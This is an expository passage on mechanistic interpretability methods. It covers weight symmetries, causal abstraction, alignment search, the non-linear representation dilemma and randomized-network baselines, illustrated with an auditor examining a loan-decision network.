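Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The hidden activations are h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

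The researchers derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task with the lowest possible training error. Some of these solutions leave the hidden layer almost unconstrained. In one demonstration, a network had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers. Other solutions also minimize the size of either the weights in both layers or the hidden activations together with the output weights. In these solutions, the training data determine how similar the hidden activations for any two inputs are, so the activations can vary only by rotations and reflections, which preserve those similarities.

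Researchers often train a decoder, a simple formula that reads some property off a network's hidden activations. When Braun and colleagues moved a network gradually from one solution to another, a decoder trained at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs never changed. Another common method compares two networks by checking how well the activations of one predict those of the other. The scores depended mainly on which types of solution the researchers compared, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function, so a high score can mislead someone who takes it as evidence that two networks work alike.

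Random errors in the weights, unlike random errors in the input, can distinguish two networks that compute the same function everywhere. Input errors add an amount to the network's average error that depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the function itself, while the effect of weight errors depends on how that function is split between the layers. Even a rescaling, which nearly everyone treats as trivial, can therefore change how a network responds to errors in its weights. In the machine that multiplies by a and then by b, small errors of equal size in both factors produce an average squared error proportional to a² + b². That sum is 13 when the factors are 2 and 3, and about 3,600 when they are 0.1 and 60, although both versions multiply by six.

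The team then trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. In one network, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. They also made changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating each unit and halving the output weights of both copies. These changes did not affect accuracy on new images, but when they added noise to the weights, the altered networks generally got worse faster than the originals.

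The elephant patterns in the hidden layers would not arise by accident. Braun and colleagues note that ordinary training may favor solutions with small weights, which would explain why real networks often have orderly hidden layers. Someone who knew how a network had been trained could use this to rule out some mechanisms, but that would be evidence about the network's history, which matching outputs could not replace, however many there were.

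### When behavior does fix the weights

A network's behavior can sometimes reveal what is inside it. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert proved a theorem about ReLU networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it. For almost any such network, there is a bounded region of inputs such that any other typical network of the same architecture that gives the same outputs throughout the region has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. In the same year, Rolnick and Kording showed how to recover a ReLU network's architecture and weights, up to those two changes, by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

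These results are possible because a ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a unit switches on or off. The positions and sizes of the bends carry information about individual units. The theorem does not cover networks A and B because their hidden layer is wider than their input. In each network, both units switch on at x = 0, so the output has a single bend, and its size gives only the sum of their contributions.

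Theorems like these compare a network only with other networks of the same form, so they don't cover an auditor's tree, even if it matches the network everywhere. They would show that only one set of weights could produce this behavior, but not that her nine questions describe what those weights do.

She also has a finite number of samples, whereas Phuong and Lampert require exact agreement throughout a region. Armenta gives an example in which two networks have nearly equal outputs but very different sensitivity to their input. The first network always outputs 0. The second outputs 0 up to some point, climbs to 0.01 with a slope of one million, and stays there. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01. On the climb, which is only a hundred-millionth of a unit wide, the second network is extremely sensitive to its input, while the first is not sensitive at all. If the auditor tested 3,000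 random inputs between 0 and 1, the chance that any of them fell on the climb would be about 0.003%.

An outsider who used Rolnick and Kording's method to recover a network's weights could build a copy of the network and intervene on it as freely as its owner can. But the outsider would still have to work out how to get from the weights to an explanation, as insiders already do.

### Explanations inside the network

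In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) think that this problem has a definite answer. They separate behavioral faithfulness, which amounts to fidelity, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network's internal mechanism step by step. The second kind makes sense only if there is something inside the network for an explanation to match. They argue that there is, because a network that does well on new data must have picked up some of the structure in its training data, and its internal computations amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation and claim that each network has only one.

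Their argument uses Putnam's "no miracles" reasoning twice. First, it would be a miracle if networks predicted so well while their internal states corresponded to nothing in the world. Second, it would be a miracle if a researcher's explanation were badly wrong yet correctly predicted the activations at every layer and how they responded to interventions. The second step requires much more evidence than the auditor's record contains, so even these defenders of explanation would not accept her tree based on its outputs alone.

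The argument makes it reasonable to think that a successful explanation gets something right, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could succeed. In small networks, researchers have counted many successful explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and how they want to use it. They could reply that the network contains one mechanism, which people describe at different levels of detail. An auditor would then need a way to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same mechanism.

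Their formal definition doesn't provide it. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. Networks A and B have the same activations on every input, so a perfect description of A would count as perfectly faithful to B, although it would be wrong about how much unit 2 contributes. The definition can also be too strict. If someone doubles unit 1's input weight in network A and halves its output weight, the unit's activation doubles and nothing else changes. A description of the original network would no longer match, though hardly anyone would say that the mechanism was new. Elsewhere in the paper, they require an explanation to match the network's causal structure at each stage. That requirement would distinguish A from B, but only if the test includes interventions.

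### Differences of description

A defender of stable prediction can reply that rival mechanisms are perhaps often the same mechanism described in two ways, in which case an auditor loses nothing by failing to choose between them. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees Celsius and one that does so below 68 degrees Fahrenheit store different numbers, but there would be no reason to investigate which one was installed.

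Anderson's equation provides a test for this. Two mechanisms differ only in description if some translation carries every state and every step of one into the other. A consistent alignment map between a network's activations and an algorithm has to meet the same condition. The thermostats pass the test, but the two ways of computing XOR fail because no recoding of one pair of intermediate values recovers the other. So the reply works for some supposed rivals but not all.

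Other cases depend on what someone plans to do with the network. Linear networks related by a matrix Q pass Anderson's test, because Q translates between them, yet they can respond very differently to noise in their weights. This difference would matter to an engineer who plans to compress a network by rounding its weights, but not to a user who only runs it.

Networks A and B are harder to classify. They have the same hidden activations on every input, and unit 2 is always twice unit 1 when both are on. Their outputs differ only for combinations of activations that no input produces. If we insert unit 2's value at x = 3, which is 6, while each network is processing x = 1, network A outputs 1 + 6 = 7 and network B outputs 1.5 + 4.5 = 6. This state would never occur naturally, but anyone who edits a network or removes part of it creates such states on purpose and needs to know what will happen.

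The auditor isn't planning to edit anything, so a tree that matched the network on every possible application would answer her question about postcodes. Because the tree ignores postcodes, a perfect match would mean that changing an applicant's postcode could never change the network's decision, however the network processed the postcode internally. But she has only six months of real applications, and some of the mechanisms that fit those records would reject an applicant solely because of a change in postcode.

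## The case for causal abstraction, and how it can become too easy to satisfy

Unlike the auditor, the bank's engineers can intervene on the loan network's internal values. Advocates of causal abstraction think an explanation has to predict the results of these interventions correctly. In their view, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. This test can rule out an algorithm even if its output matches the network's on every possible input. But the test requires a translation between the network and the algorithm, and almost any algorithm can pass if any translation is allowed.

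### Changing both and comparing

For example, in one task from psychology, someone sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that both match or both differ. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a small ReLU network that carries out this algorithm on four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer has four units. Two of them compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the other two do the same for x₃ and x₄. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the first two units are both 0 if x₁ and x₂ match, and otherwise one of them is 1. The alignment map therefore sets B₁ to 1 if the first two units are equal and to 0 otherwise.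 It sets B₂ from the other two units in the same way.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on a base input, (1, 1, 0, 1), and wants to know what would happen if B₁ had the value it takes on a source input, (1, 0, 0, 0). In the algorithm, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0 on the base input, so the output is 0. B₁ is 0 on the source input. Substituting that value into the base run makes B₁ and B₂ both 0, so the output becomes 1. To test this on the network, she replaces the first two units' base values, 0 and 0, with their source values, 1 and 0, and lets the later layers run. The network's output, once translated, is also 1.

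Causal abstraction requires this agreement for every intervention i in an agreed set:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ is the alignment map, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. On the left side of the equation, the experimenter intervenes and then translates, while on the right she translates first. Méloux and colleagues' consistent maps had to satisfy the same kind of equation for ordinary steps of the computation, and causal abstraction extends it to steps that someone has intervened on.

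*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation can hold without showing where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own group of units. The groups can't overlap, but some units may belong to none. In the example, B₁ has the first two hidden units and B₂ has the other two, while the four units of the second hidden layer correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

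### One swap that separates the XOR formulas

Interchange interventions, like swapping B₁'s value, can settle which version of XOR a model computes when its outputs can't. The exclusion version computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and the two-case version computes (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b). In one such test, the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1).

| Version | Value copied | On the base | On the source | Output after the swap |
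|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | a OR b | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Exclusion | a AND b | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| Two-case | a AND NOT b | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Two-case | NOT a AND b | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Both versions return 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1). But if the experimenter copies the value of "a OR b" from the (1, 1) run of the exclusion version into its (0, 0) run, the last step becomes 1 AND NOT 0, and the output is 1. In the two-case version, the intermediate values are the same on both inputs, so copying either or both of them doesn't change the output. A single intervention therefore distinguishes two formulas that give the same output on every input.

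Researchers usually perform many swaps and report interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose a network computes XOR with the two-case version, using one unit for each case, and a researcher believes it uses exclusion. She assigns "a OR b" to the first unit and "a AND b" to the second, then swaps the first unit for all 16 combinations of base and source. The network's output matches her algorithm's prediction in ten of them, so her IIA is 62.5%, although her algorithm's fidelity is 100%. The correct algorithm, with the correct assignment, would score 100% on both.

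Like fidelity, IIA is an average, and the failures may all fall on one kind of input. To find them, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) links two inputs if swapping a value between them works in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly every pair is linked. These groups separate the inputs on which the algorithm matches the model from those on which it doesn't.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a related test in 2022, called causal scrubbing, which checks whether the differences an explanation treats as irrelevant really are irrelevant. The researcher replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network's behavior should stay the same. For example, the exclusion version has the same intermediate values on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so copying any of them between these inputs should change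 nothing. In a network that uses the two-case version, copying "NOT a AND b" from (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, which refutes the exclusion explanation.

### Searching for the variables

Trained networks seldom keep a variable in a distinct group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe researchers who trained a network on the task with two pairs and couldn't match the algorithm to whole neurons. The researchers found a match after rotating a layer's activations, which means describing the same activations along new axes.

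Suppose a network's later layers use only the sum of two neurons' activations. The activations are 3 and 1 on the base input, and 0 and 2 on the source input, so the sums are 4 and 2. Copying only the first neuron's activation from the source to the base gives 0 and 1, whose sum of 1 matches neither input. The experimenter can instead describe the activations by their sum and difference. She copies the source's sum of 2, keeps the base's difference of 2, and converts back to activations of 2 and 0. The network then has the source's value of the variable and is otherwise unchanged.

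Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the choice of axes. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions, k, the variable may occupy. DAS starts with an initial rotation of the layer's activations. For many pairs of inputs, a base and a source, it rotates both sets of activations, copies k dimensions from source to base, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and adjusts the rotation to bring the two closer. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs that were not used in the search.

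*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which uses DAS to study how language models choose pronouns, takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis, as is usual. That inference would be safe if the researcher had fixed the alignment map in advance, as in the hand-built network, because the network could then easily have failed the test. But DAS trains the map to pass the test, so how much a high score shows depends on how often a map could pass with the wrong algorithm.

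### Any network, any algorithm

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost any physical object runs almost any program if running a program only means passing through states that someone can map onto the program's states. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another, a requirement that causal abstraction makes precise.

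Causal abstraction is not enough on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild conditions, if researchers may use any invertible alignment map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The kind of abstraction in the theorem covers interchange interventions, the kind researchers mostly perform.

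The theorem depends mainly on two conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, so that the network never completely loses the information about which input it received. At every layer, for each possible output, there must also be some activations that would make the remaining layers produce it. The theorem also assumes that the inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can, and that the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables with a spare unit in each layer.

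These conditions are plausible for real networks. The team proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, satisfies the first condition with probability 1 if its weights are random and rounding is ignored. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The second condition can fail in language models, which sometimes can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems to be rare.

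The proof constructs a map in two stages. The first handles the activations that inputs produce naturally. The inputs can be listed, and there are far more real numbers than items on a list, so the map can give each of these activations a code in which every coordinate identifies the input. One coordinate represents the algorithm's variable, whose value can be looked up from the input.

The second stage deals with swaps. Copying one coordinate from a source into a base creates a mixed code. If no input produces that code naturally, it doesn't yet correspond to any activations, so the map's designer can choose which ones to assign. The designer works out what the algorithm would output after the swap, finds unused activations that make the network produce that output, and assigns them to the code. There are always enough unused activations to do this for every such code, so the network passes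 every interchange test.

Such a map resembles Block's conversation machine, which had a stored reply for every remark. Whoever builds the map works out the algorithm's output for each experiment beforehand and stores it in the map. The network only has to distinguish inputs and be able to produce every output.

The XOR example shows what the first condition does. In an ideal two-case network, (0, 0) and (1, 1) have identical intermediate values, so no map, however complicated, could recover "a OR b" from them. But suppose some unit in a larger network had an activation of 0.001 on (1, 1) and 0 on (0, 0). A flexible map could use that difference to make the exclusion version pass, even if no later step in the network used it.

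### Untrained networks that pass

A theorem can prove that a map exists without showing whether anyone would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with more flexible maps. They trained a reversible neural network instead of a rotation, because it can bend the space of activations as well as rotate it.

The first experiments used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, trained to compare two pairs. With rotations, IIA fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer there in usable form. With the flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The most flexible maps still reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

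A more striking result came from Pythia, a family of open language models. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with one of them giving something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm outputs the second name, and otherwise the first. Changing this variable should therefore make the model name the giver instead.

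Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the flexible maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't pick out the recipient, so most of the computation attributed to the model must have come from the map.

As training progressed, simpler maps began to work. The 410-million-parameter model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and rotations came close only when training was complete. This suggests that training makes the variable easier to access, although the change can't be detected from the IIA of the most flexible map.

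On the task with two pairs, however, no map did much better than chance for an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first object. Sutter and colleagues traced this to the map's limited capacity. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the map's IIA stayed below 55%, but when trained on only 1,000, it passed 99% on those same 1,000 examples. Geiger and colleagues stress that such maps are hard to find, which is fair for this algorithm but not for the names task.

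Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only simple maps may miss variables that a network stores in a complicated way, but if they allow any map, they learn almost nothing about the network from a passing result.

### An earlier dispute about dormant pathways

Researchers had doubts about rotations before this theorem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that swapping the value along a rotated direction can change a network's output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

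The loan network could have this problem. Suppose one hidden unit, d, is 1 for applicants from the city center and −1 for everyone else, and no later layer uses it. Another unit, s, is 0 for every applicant, but a positive value would cause a refusal. An engineer takes a base applicant from outside the center, whose sum d + s and difference d − s are both −1. She replaces the sum with that of a source applicant from the center, which is 1, and keeps the difference. Now d is 0 and s is 1, so the network refuses the loan. The swap caused the refusal by turning a difference in d, which has no effect, into a positive value of s, which is otherwise always 0. The engineer could wrongly conclude that the network had been using location.

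Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They explored what further evidence would show that a direction is the one the network uses, and did not conclude that researchers should stop swapping directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that explanations anyone would find reasonable can count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarize one of the reply's points in *Parasite Features*, a genuine feature may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention isn't unfaithful just because it involves such a direction. In the earlier example, where later layers use the sum of two neurons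 but not their difference, a feature that the network wrote only into the first neuron would change both.

This reply weakens the general objection but doesn't help with the loan example, where the network never uses location. The engineer would need evidence besides the swap to tell the two situations apart.

### Keeping the map simple

The most common response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Researchers often expect networks to store variables along straight directions in activation space, partly because later layers can easily read them there.

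Sutter and colleagues' own data from 2025 give this response some support. They trained each network to carry out one of two algorithms for the same logical task, so they knew which one it used. With rotations, the right algorithm scored nearly perfectly in the layer where they had put it, and the wrong one scored about 75% in one case and 65% in the other. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared. Rotations therefore identified the right algorithm in this test, but the conditions were favorable because the training had put the variables directly into groups of neurons.

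A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss causal variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols, with each symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. They knew of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable, but such a variable would be hard to find with a tool that searches only for linear ones.

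A failed search is also hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes searching two versions of a language model for the digit carried between columns in four-digit problems. The learned rotations worked on only one of 64 held-out pairs for one version and eight of 64 for the other. They had done about as badly on the pairs used to choose among them. Perhaps neither version stores the carry as a separate variable, or perhaps both store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

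*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and does not learn a map. It simplifies a network by keeping some activations and replacing others, and the kept activations are themselves the variables of the simpler model. This rules out a learned map that supplies an answer the network didn't compute. But it also gives up what made DAS useful, the ability to find a variable spread across many neurons.

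Even linear maps can pass for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* shows this by combining two directions in a network. Inputs separate by some property along the first, and moving along the second changes the output. The paper proves that if both directions exist and the inputs are well enough separated, some invertible linear map makes the property appear to control the output, even if the network never connects the two. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. The second direction can be one the network uses all the time, unlike the silent unit in the loan example.

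The team first tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the woman are"). They used rotations followed by an extra linear transformation of just two dimensions. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found maps under which changing the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb from singular to plural.

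The second case is more worrying because researchers might believe the algorithm. It concerns the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For example, 27 plus 64 is 91, with a carry from the ones column, so an intervention that removes the carry should change the answer to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry with rotations in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that gets over 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible maps yielded something that passed the swap test on held-out problems.

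Sutter and colleagues then examined the two dimensions the map had picked out. If the model had been using them to carry, sums with and without a carry would have sat in different output regions. Instead, all the original prompts sat in a middle zone where nothing changed, and the intervention pushed them out of it at right angles to the direction that separated carry from no-carry sums. Deleting the two dimensions lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. As they note, language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop is strong evidence rather than proof that the model wasn't using these dimensions.

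Swapping a supposed variable's value can show that changing it is enough to produce an effect. An experimenter can also delete the variable to test whether the network needs it for the task. If deleting it makes almost no difference, the network probably doesn't need it.

### Charging for complexity and testing on new cases

Another response is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. The Pythia results are one reason to do this, because the trained model needed a simpler map than the untrained one. A researcher could report IIA for maps of increasing size, or run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores.

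Nobody has settled how heavily to penalize complexity. Researchers who train decoders have argued over the same question for years. They have tried limiting what a decoder can memorize, measuring the trade-off between its size and accuracy, and preferring the decoder with the shortest description. Akaike could connect his penalty per parameter to predictive accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a similar penalty for alignment maps. Without one, two researchers could look at the same curve of IIA against map size and disagree about whether the network runs the algorithm.

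A third response is to require that the map work on cases unlike those used to find it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, so a map could rely on memorized facts about those names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, the map for the untrained model failed. For the fully trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well.

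This is good evidence that the trained model has something the untrained one lacks. But the result depended on what the researchers counted as new. Both models passed a test on new sentences, and only a test on new names separated them. The auditor also has to decide what counts as new when she picks new applicants. And a new test set doesn't guard against every false match. The map for the carried 1 also worked on held-out problems, because the two directions it connected were present for all of them.

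### What the explanation is for

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but still use a permissive definition, under which a network implements an algorithm if some map in an agreed class makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. They point out that someone can use even a strange map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation.

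They compare the algorithm for two pairs with a circuit that computes B₁, then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without computing B₂. An observer can still recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ and the final answer agree, and the circuit even implements the original algorithm under some translation. But changing B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed means rewriting the step that computes the final answer so that it ignores the first pair. Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use the algorithm.

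According to Geiger and colleagues, this intuition comes from wanting explanations that extend to new situations. A child who compares shapes and faces by the two-step algorithm should also be able to compare arrows once she can tell up from down. That prediction depends on how she represents "same". If the explanation relies on internal states unrelated to how she handles information, it gives no reason to expect her to succeed with arrows.

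They also give three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The unit d in the loan example fails the second condition because no later layer uses the information it carries about location. These conditions give researchers a reason to reject some maps that IIA accepts.

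These conditions don't provide an independent check, however. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to think that a state's meaning comes largely from its role in the algorithm. If so, a researcher who has chosen the wrong algorithm may assign the wrong meanings and find that they fit. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the kind of system and the task, so auditors would have no single standard to adopt.

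Their answer also brings causal abstraction closer to the view that an explanation should predict, though the predictions should extend to new kinds of input, further training and the effects of interventions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which causal variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behavior on variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. Karvonen and colleagues had found no predictive gain from tools that only read activations, so the two results together give some reason to think that intervening on activations can reveal more than reading them.

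### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these responses start with a proposed algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead start with two networks and ask whether the same interpretation fits both, even if nobody knows what that interpretation is. They call this interpretive equivalence, and they define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

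No one can check every such network, so Sun and Toneva use samples. In each network, they alter components that don't contribute to the behavior, which produces variants that should share the original's interpretation. They then measure how well a linear transformation maps one network's hidden activations onto another's. If the two original networks work in the same way, a variant of the first should be about as close to variants of the second as to other variants of the first. Their score, congruity, is 1 when variants of the same network are closer exactly half the time and 0 when they are always closer.

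They first tested it on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs did little to distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The score therefore captured degrees of similarity that a yes-or-no test would miss.

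They compared Pythia models with GPT-2 models, an older family from OpenAI, on the task of naming a recipient. Other researchers had found by hand that the Pythia models use much the same circuit as one another and that GPT-2 models use a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier findings, although differences in the families' training data and design might account for some of the gap.

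If the method holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works in the same way. The method doesn't describe the algorithm, so it can't replace the search for an explanation, and someone still has to know which components are safe to alter. It also inherits the assumption that linear similarity between activations is the right thing to measure. Armenta's networks A and B use their activations differently, but the distance between them on this measure is zero because the activations are identical.

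## The case for trusting only a stated claim, tested against its rivals

Causal abstraction leaves the auditor with many possible maps and no agreed standard for choosing among them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this problem to incomplete questions. It argues that an auditor can judge whether a surrogate is right only after specifying what it has to answer about the network, which other surrogates it competes with, and how to score a wrong answer. Judging the surrogate is then an ordinary problem of statistical inference, and the auditor can work out how far her evidence settles the question.

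### Queries, candidates and errors

The paper calls each question about the network a query. Some queries concern ordinary behavior, such as what the network decides about a particular application. Others concern interventions, such as what it would decide if someone held a certain unit at 0. A researcher chooses a distribution μ, which sets how often each query comes up, a class of admissible surrogates, and an error measure D, which compares two answers. The expected error of a surrogate e is then

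L(e) = average, over queries q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

Suppose the auditor's tree has matched the network on every real application, but the network would reverse 4% of its decisions if she changed only the postcode. The tree ignores postcodes, so it predicts no reversals. Its expected error rate is 0 if all her queries are about real applications, 2% if half are about applications with an altered postcode, and 4% if all are. Only the queries differ between these cases, so an error rate means little to a reader who doesn't know which queries were used.

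Several familiar scores fit this formula. Interchange-intervention accuracy, for example, is 1 − L(e) when every interchange intervention is equally likely and each wrong prediction counts as 1. Researchers who report it have already chosen a set of queries, usually by following convention.

The paper calls these three choices together an interpretability task. The task is identifiable if a single surrogate in the class has the lowest expected error, trivial differences aside. If several surrogates tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them, not just the one the software happened to return.

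The same vocabulary separates four problems that researchers often lump together as fragility.

| Problem | What happens | How the auditor might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings | Another six months of applications would give her a different tree |
| Misspecification | Even the best surrogate in the class fits badly | No tree with nine branches comes close to matching the network |
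| Non-identifiability | Incompatible surrogates fit equally well | A tree that uses income and one that uses postcode both match every decision |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | She measures agreement on decisions and reports that the network ignores postcodes |

More data of the same kind reduces only estimation error. The lowest expected error any surrogate in the class can reach measures misspecification, and the remedy is a richer class. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems, because a researcher can do everything else correctly and still have no reason to prefer one explanation to another.

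### When a network has a spare route

Non-identifiability can come from the surrogates or from the network. In underspecification, the class of surrogates is so flexible that many of them make the same predictions. This mainly affects methods that predict from inputs or activations, including the auditor's tree. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behavior on their own. This mainly affects researchers who intervene, because when they switch off one pathway, another may produce it instead.

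According to the paper, the main remedy for underspecification is to restrict the class, for example by limiting the size of the trees. But an auditor who admits only trees without postcodes will necessarily get a tree without postcodes. The paper says she should report the restriction so that readers treat it as an assumption, not a finding.

Overdetermination, where more than one cause is enough to produce an output, requires richer queries. The paper's example is a tiny network with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is A OR B. The candidate explanations are circuits that keep A, B, both or neither, and hold any internal unit they leave out at 0. Wrong predictions are in bold.

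| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A | 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| Circuit with B | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | **0** | **0** | **0** |

Three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs: one with only unit A, one with only unit B, and one with both. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit, but the two single-unit circuits are tied. Because the units play identical roles, no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. The two interventions rule out both single-unit circuits and leave the one with both units, which anyone choosing the smallest circuit would have discarded.

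A perfect surrogate has to answer every query about the network correctly, so adding queries can rule out candidates but not restore them. Removing queries may readmit candidates that had failed, but it can't make an explanation unique. This argument assumes that at least one candidate answers every query exactly. If all of them make mistakes, as real surrogates do, new queries may change which candidate scores best.

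In the example, the useful interventions were obvious. In a large network, backup pathways may activate only in certain contexts, and according to the paper, finding the right interventions is then an open problem.

### Whether a random network would pass

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The researchers ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to succeed by chance.

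The equivalent of a dead salmon in AI is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. A researcher can apply her method to the trained network, apply it again to B randomized copies, and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means randomized networks seldom do as well as the trained one. With 20 randomized copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can need little compute.

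The paper applied the test to linear decoders that used the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google, to predict whether a film review was positive. The decoders beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomized ones at any layer. Decoders that identified parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the randomized ones only at the middle layers. The other layers also contained information about parts of speech, but much of it came from the representations of individual words and remained after passing through random layers.

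A third experiment shows that a finding can pass the test. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the initial representations of place names already predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference was far larger than chance would explain. The training had therefore improved the predictions, though by much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

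The paper calls this a low bar. Passing the test rules out one rival hypothesis, that any network of the same shape would give the same result. The test would have exposed the flexible alignment maps that scored perfectly on untrained models, but the auditor couldn't use it to determine whether a trained network uses income or postcode. Researchers also have to choose what to randomize. Randomizing every weight tests whether the method finds anything that came from training, while keeping the word representations and randomizing the later layers tests whether those layers contribute.

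### Realists, simplicity and usefulness

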